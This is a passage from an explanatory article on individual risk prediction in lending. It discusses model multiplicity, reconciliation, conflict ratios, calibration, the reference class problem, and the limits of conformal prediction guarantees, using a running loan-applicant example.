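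### Can the models be made to agree?

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that two people who agree on the data can't agree to disagree about risks. If their models differ substantially, they can use the cases where the models differ to show that at least one model is wrong and to improve it. Repeating this leads to models that agree about almost everyone and that both people accept as better than the originals.

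This is consistent with the four-corner example. No classifier could be improved there because Marx and colleagues considered only linear ones, whereas reconciliation can produce a model of another type. Treat classifiers A and B as forecasts of 0 or 100 percent. For the 50 borrowers with high debt, A forecasts that all will default and B that none will. Half of them defaulted, so a forecast of 50 percent for this group would be better than either. Comparing this new forecast with C would show that everyone with high debt alone defaulted, so the forecast for them should rise to 100 percent. The corrected model is more accurate than any of the four classifiers but is no longer a simple weighted sum.

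Haghighat and colleagues turned the idea into a practical procedure:

1. Find the two models whose predicted risks differ most on a set of held-back cases.
2. Select the cases where one of them gives a clearly higher risk than the other.
3. Check which model's risks are further from the real outcomes in those cases.
4. Shift that model's risks up or down by a fixed amount, towards the outcomes and the average of all the models.
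5. Keep the change only if it reduces the model's error, then repeat.

They counted two models as disagreeing about a case if their predicted risks differed by more than five percentage points. The procedure reduced such disagreements by 91 to 99.8 percent on the four data sets, while accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +2.6 percent compared with simple averaging. Because the procedure pulls the models towards their average by design, greater agreement is not in itself a sign that the predicted risks are right.

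Reconciliation probably reduces interpretability more than any of the other remedies. It adds a list of exceptions to a scorecard, and each exception applies only where the scorecard's risk estimate differs from another model's. To understand one decision, a reader would have to run both models and follow every correction. Haghighat and colleagues suggest fitting a single readable model to the reconciled predictions. That could restore readability, but several readable models might fit those predictions equally well and still disagree about some applicants.

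### Reporting the disagreement

Marx and colleagues want developers to report multiplicity as they report error rates, so that the people affected can have a say in what happens next, but they don't recommend one remedy for every situation. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose calculating a conflict ratio for each individual, which is the share of good models that disagree with the majority decision about that person. If 140 of a lender's 200 models would refuse an applicant and 60 would approve her, her conflict ratio is 0.3. The maximum is 0.5, when the models divide equally. The researchers recommend human review when the ratio is high.

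A lender doesn't need to find every good model to estimate this. On a version of the Florida data, Frohnapfel and colleagues found that 500 decision trees gave conflicting predictions for 48 percent of people, compared with 52 percent for the complete set of more than two million. The 500 trees came this close partly because the researchers varied the training data as well as the settings. In another experiment, they varied only the settings and missed much of the conflict. The 1,100 logistic regressions may have shown so little conflict for the same reason. A conflict ratio of zero therefore doesn't prove that a decision is secure, because the models may be too alike.

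Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that conflict ratios could help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires information about accuracy for "specific persons" as well as overall. The Act doesn't mention conflict ratios, and the technical standards on accuracy were still unfinished when they wrote.

Reporting how many equally accurate models disagree reduces interpretability the least, because the lender can keep a single readable model and add one number to each decision. A refusal letter could give the applicant's main reasons and add that 30 percent of the equally accurate models the lender tried would have approved her. She couldn't learn this from the formula, and it would give her a good reason to ask a person to review her case.

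## Does understanding the model show whether its decision about one person is right?

The lender's formula gives our applicant a 43 percent risk of default. Understanding how the formula produces that figure doesn't show whether the lender was right to refuse her.

If the figure is accurate, about 43 of every 100 applicants like her will default, but she herself will either default or repay. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) includes an old objection to applying such figures to individuals. Suppose 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend. According to the objection, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from that group has an 80 percent chance of reoffending, because he is either certain to reoffend or certain not to.

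The lender can set a sensible policy without settling this. Suppose it earns $2,000 on each repaid loan and loses $3,000 on each default. If it lent to all 100 applicants, it would earn $114,000 and lose $129,000, so it is better off refusing them all, even though 57 would have repaid. Our applicant wants to know whether she is one of the 57, and she can't find out by reading the formula.

### When is a risk estimate accurate?

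A single outcome can't show whether 43 percent was accurate, since both repayment and default are consistent with it, so developers check many cases at once. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls predictions calibrated for a set of cases if they add up to the number of events that occur. A hundred predictions of 0.43 add up to 43, so they are calibrated if 43 people default.

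Developers usually check each level of risk separately. They sort the $n$ cases into $B$ bins of similar predicted risk and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert\hat{p}_b-\bar{p}_b\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in a bin, $\hat{p}_b$ is their average predicted risk, and $\bar{p}_b$ is the share for whom the event happened. Watson-Daniels and colleagues report that the two rival models that gave one person risks of 9.3 and 40 percent had calibration errors of 17 and 16 percent. Calibration therefore gave almost no reason to prefer either estimate for that person.

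A calibrated model can also be nearly useless for telling people apart. Of the 400 borrowers in the earlier table on debt and late payments, 70 defaulted. Each of these models is perfectly calibrated on them:

| What the model uses | High debt, two or more late payments | High debt, fewer late payments | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Debt only | 25% | 25% | 10% |
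| Debt and late payments | 40% | 10% | 10% |

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a weather forecaster who always announces a 50 percent chance of rain in a place where it rains every other day. These forecasts are calibrated, but so are those of someone with a crystal ball who is always right. A stricter test checks calibration on a subset of days, such as every second day, and the first forecaster fails it. The strictest test Dawid considers allows any subset that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that follow two rainy days.

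A lender can test its model in the same way. The model that gives everyone 17.5 percent fails when the lender checks it on borrowers with high debt and several late payments. But the lender can't check groups defined by facts it never recorded. It also can't rely on past calibration if its decisions change what happens to people, as with the pneumonia patients who got extra care because they had asthma.

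### One person, many groups

The table gives a borrower with high debt and several late payments a risk of 17.5, 25 or 40 percent, and each figure is the true default rate for a group she belongs to. This is the reference class problem, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) illustrates with insurance. An insurer that asks only for a client's age estimates his risk from people born in the same year, and gets a different result than if it had used all men.

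It is not clear that the insurer should use the narrowest group it can. Dawid considers this question for Sam, who wants to know his risk of dying within a year. Statisticians could match him with people of the same age, sex, smoking habits, diet and so on. But 20 yes-or-no facts define more than a million groups, and with enough facts Sam would be alone in his group. Dawid sees little evidence that the death rate would settle at some "deep" value before then.

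Sometimes neither of two groups is narrower than the other. In another of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ.

Letting Karl retake the exam many times wouldn't necessarily reveal his true risk either. If each failure damages his confidence and each success improves it, his long-run failure rate depends partly on luck in the early attempts, so it would be odd to treat that rate as the risk he faced the first time.

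People often overlook which group a risk figure describes. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. Dawid found the apparent source on a genetic testing company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with mutations in either of two genes.

### Does an individual risk exist?

Dawid also tries starting from individual risks instead of groups. Suppose two forecasters use the same information about a long series of people, and both pass every calibration test that anyone could construct from that information. Dawid proved in 1982 that their forecasts must get closer and closer together as the series goes on. This almost implies that each person has a correct risk, given the information.

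However, the result holds only in the limit. Someone could change the forecasts for any finite number of people, including our applicant, and the forecasts would still pass the tests. Also, no general method is sure to produce forecasts that pass.

The estimated risk also depends on what the lender knows about each applicant. Suppose 100 applicants have the same debt ratio, late payments and years in the job as ours, and 20 of them have a relative who has promised to cover missed payments. Three of those 20 default, and so do 40 of the other 80. The lender's estimate of 43 percent is correct for the whole hundred, but a lender that asked about guarantors would estimate 15 percent for the 20 who have one and 50 percent for the other 80.

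Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist. A risk is a person's assessment based on what they know, and others have reason to trust it if that person's earlier assessments matched what happened. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, also argue that truly individual risks don't exist, because a patient belongs to an infinite number of groups.

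Höltgen extends this view to dice and roulette wheels. On this account, every probability comes from a prediction method, which involves choosing which information to use and turning it into a number. Even the equal chances on a roulette wheel depend on ignoring how the ball is moving. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that measured the ball's motion and predicted the results better.

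The philosopher Karl Popper disagreed. He thought a single coin toss could have a real tendency to land heads, much as a lump of arsenic has a tendency to kill whoever eats it. Dawid objects that this view gives little guidance on how to measure the tendency, except from frequencies in some group.

The lender can largely avoid this dispute. Whether our applicant has a real tendency to default or is already certain to repay, the lender will see at most one outcome from her loan and can't work out her risk from that. It can estimate the risk for people described by its three features, and data on enough borrowers can show if that estimate is wrong.

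### What more data can and can't fix

Statisticians often divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the best possible model, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is the randomness that would remain even with that model. If the lender had records of a billion borrowers, it could learn almost exactly how often people with our applicant's features default. But if that rate was 43 percent, the lender still wouldn't know whether she would default.

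The distinction is disputable because "more data" can mean more borrowers or more facts about each one. More borrowers wouldn't remove the uncertainty remaining at 43 percent, but asking about guarantors would remove some of it, because part of the apparent randomness came from a missing feature. Höltgen therefore rejects the idea of two fundamentally different kinds of probability. The distinction is still useful for a fixed list of features, as long as nobody mistakes the remaining uncertainty for a permanent fact about the applicant.

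With a readable model, we can easily see how uncertainty about the weights affects one prediction. Suppose the weight of 0.6 for late payments has a standard error of 0.1, meaning it would typically vary by about that much between samples of borrowers. The usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 0.2. Our applicant has two late payments, so the margin on her log-odds is about 0.4, and her risk could be anywhere from 33 to 52 percent. Uncertainty about this weight doesn't affect the prediction for an applicant with no late payments.

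When several weights are uncertain, the variance of the log-odds $s$ is

$$\text{Var}(s)=\sum_i x_i^2\,\text{Var}(w_i)+2\sum_{i<j}x_ix_j\,\text{Cov}(w_i,w_j)$$

where $x_i$ is the value of a feature and $w_i$ its weight. If the debt weight also has a standard error, of 0.005, and the two errors are unrelated, the range widens to between 30 and 56 percent. But correlated features often have errors in opposite directions, because training can move weight from one to the other. With a correlation of −0.5 between the errors, the range is back to 33 to 52 percent.

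These ranges describe uncertainty about the default rate of people like her, which is easy to confuse with uncertainty about what she will do. Dawid criticises a 2007 paper by Hart, Michie and Cooke for this kind of confusion. They imagined a player who wins unless he draws a diamond, and calculated that his 75 percent chance of winning a single draw had a margin of 12 to 99 percent. But the chance is exactly 75 percent for any well-shuffled pack, so the player is uncertain only about whether he will win.

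A margin based on standard errors also leaves out the effect of developers' choices. Barreñada and colleagues measured this effect in models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They used 594 versions of the procedure, varying the type of model, how they defined and handled the measurements, and which of three hospitals the training patients came from. They trained each version on 100 random samples and applied all 59,400 models to the same 100 patients.

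When only the sample varied, the middle 95 percent of the models' risk estimates for a patient spanned 22 percentage points on average with 400 training patients, and 4 points with 10,000. When everything varied, the range was still 39 points with 10,000 patients. For one patient, it was 99 points. On average, 11 percent of the models disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk was above the 10 percent threshold for surgery.

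The estimates varied this much even though the models did well on the usual measures. The size of the ranges depends on which versions the researchers included, and a hospital might have good reasons to reject some of those versions. But the researchers used the same six features in every version, which probably made the ranges too narrow. They argue that doctors can still use such models, because a model can improve outcomes for patients overall even when its estimate for any one patient is very uncertain.

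### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction deals with uncertainty about the outcome itself. Instead of a risk, it gives a set of possible outcomes, and it guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. The version that Vovk (2012) analyses in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* would work like this for a lender that accepts a 20 percent error rate:

1. Train the model on some of the past borrowers and set the others aside. Here there are nine others.
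2. For each of the nine, record the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose these scores are 0.15, 0.35, 0.50, 0.62, 0.70, 0.81, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.96.
3. Find the score that each possible outcome would have for the new applicant. Ours has a risk of 43 percent, so "default" scores 0.43 and "repay" scores 0.57.
4. For each outcome, count the past scores that are no higher, add one and divide by ten. This gives 3/10 for "default" and 4/10 for "repay".
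5. Keep every outcome with a result above 0.2.

Both outcomes stay in the set, so the lender learns only that our applicant will either default or repay. For an applicant with a 10 percent risk, "default" gets 1/10 and "repay" gets 8/10, so the set contains only "repay".

The guarantee depends on the new applicant coming from the same population as the nine borrowers. If she does, the score of her real outcome is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The method leaves out the real outcome only if its score is in one of the lowest two places, which happens at most 20 percent of the time. This is true even if the model is bad, although a bad model will produce more sets that contain both outcomes. The guarantee may fail if the population changes, for instance in a recession.

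For a numerical outcome, the set is usually a range around the prediction. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drug to lower her blood pressure by 10 to 15 points. With 95 percent coverage, such statements are true for at least 95 percent of patients on average. But they could be false for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older patients.

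### Why nobody can guarantee this for every individual

A patient would naturally prefer a guarantee for people exactly like her. If $C$ is the prediction set, $X$ is a new person's features and $Y$ is the outcome, this means

$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

for almost every possible $x$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate. Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that no method can achieve this usefully from a finite amount of data without making assumptions about how features and outcomes are related. For numerical outcomes, the ranges would have to be infinitely long. For yes-or-no outcomes with 90 percent coverage, each answer would have to be in the set at least 90 percent of the time, so both would be there at least 80 percent of the time.

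This is because past data can't rule out an unexpected outcome at one exact point. Two worlds could be identical except that people with almost exactly our applicant's features always default in one and always repay in the other. If such people are rare enough, the lender's records will almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so a method that has to work in both can't leave out either answer. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the impossibility from classical results about statistical tests.

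The theorem applies only where the chance of finding someone with exactly the same features is zero, as when a feature can take any value on a continuous scale. If the lender rounds debt ratios to whole percentages, exact matches become possible. Vovk points out that, with enough exact matches, a method could use only those and still give narrow predictions. For 90 percent coverage, the lender would need at least nine matching borrowers among those it set aside before it could exclude any outcome. Even then, the guarantee would cover people with the same three recorded features, who may differ in every other way.

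Guaranteeing a range for the risk itself is no easier. Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that ranges that have to be valid without assumptions stay wide however much data there is. By Barber's formula, if everybody's true risk were 43 percent, ranges with 90 percent coverage would have to span at least 88 percentage points on average. The range of 33 to 52 percent for our applicant is much narrower because it relies on the assumption that the logistic formula has the right form.

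### Guarantees that are still possible

Lei and Wasserman show that a method can get arbitrarily close to the individual guarantee as the data grow, if we assume that similar people have similar outcomes in a precise mathematical sense. The lender has to decide whether that assumption is reasonable.

Another option is to guarantee coverage for groups, but guaranteeing it for every possible group is still too much to ask, even if only large groups count. Barber and colleagues consider 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. All of a method's errors could fall in one such group, so a developer can do little better than aim for 99.5 percent coverage overall, which usually makes the ranges very wide.

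The requirement becomes manageable if the developer chooses the groups in advance. Vovk's method can calibrate separately for men and women, so that each group has a 5 percent error rate, rather than 10 percent for men and none for women. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends this to any finite list of groups, even if they overlap. A lender could therefore guarantee coverage for people under 30 and for people with late payments. But a 26-year-old with late payments belongs to both groups, and the lender would have no guarantee for people in both unless it had listed them as a separate group. The developer still faces the reference class problem when choosing which groups to list.

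A guarantee for the whole population also limits how many individuals can have low coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that with 90 percent coverage overall, at least half of all cases must have coverage of 80 percent or more, and at least four-fifths must have 50 percent or more. But a tenth of people could still have no coverage at all, and the bound doesn't identify them.

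### What a reader can add

None of these guarantees requires a readable model, since conformal prediction works just as well with a black box. But readability can help a person notice a relevant fact that the model lacks. Anyone who sees that the loan formula uses only debt, late payments and years in the job can tell that it leaves out guarantors. If our applicant has one, she can argue that 43 percent is the wrong figure for her, even though it is correct for people who match her on those three features.

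Dawid thinks that people with access to more detailed information should use it, but he also sees a case for limiting a risk score to a few simple features, perhaps fixed by law. The calibration of such a score is easier to check because each group contains more people. Individuals could appeal if the score left out something important about them, though they would have to argue convincingly. Appealing is much easier for people who can see what the score includes.

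A loan officer who notices a missing fact still doesn't know how much it should change the risk. The lender would need records of past borrowers with guarantors to know that their risk is 15 percent rather than 35. Without those records, the officer has to rely on judgement, and, citing the psychologist Paul Meehl, Dawid warns that professionals are often far too confident in theirs. People can also overlook an obvious problem even with the formula in front of them, as those who priced flats in New York did. A lender that allows appeals should therefore record why its staff overruled the score and check later whether those borrowers repaid.
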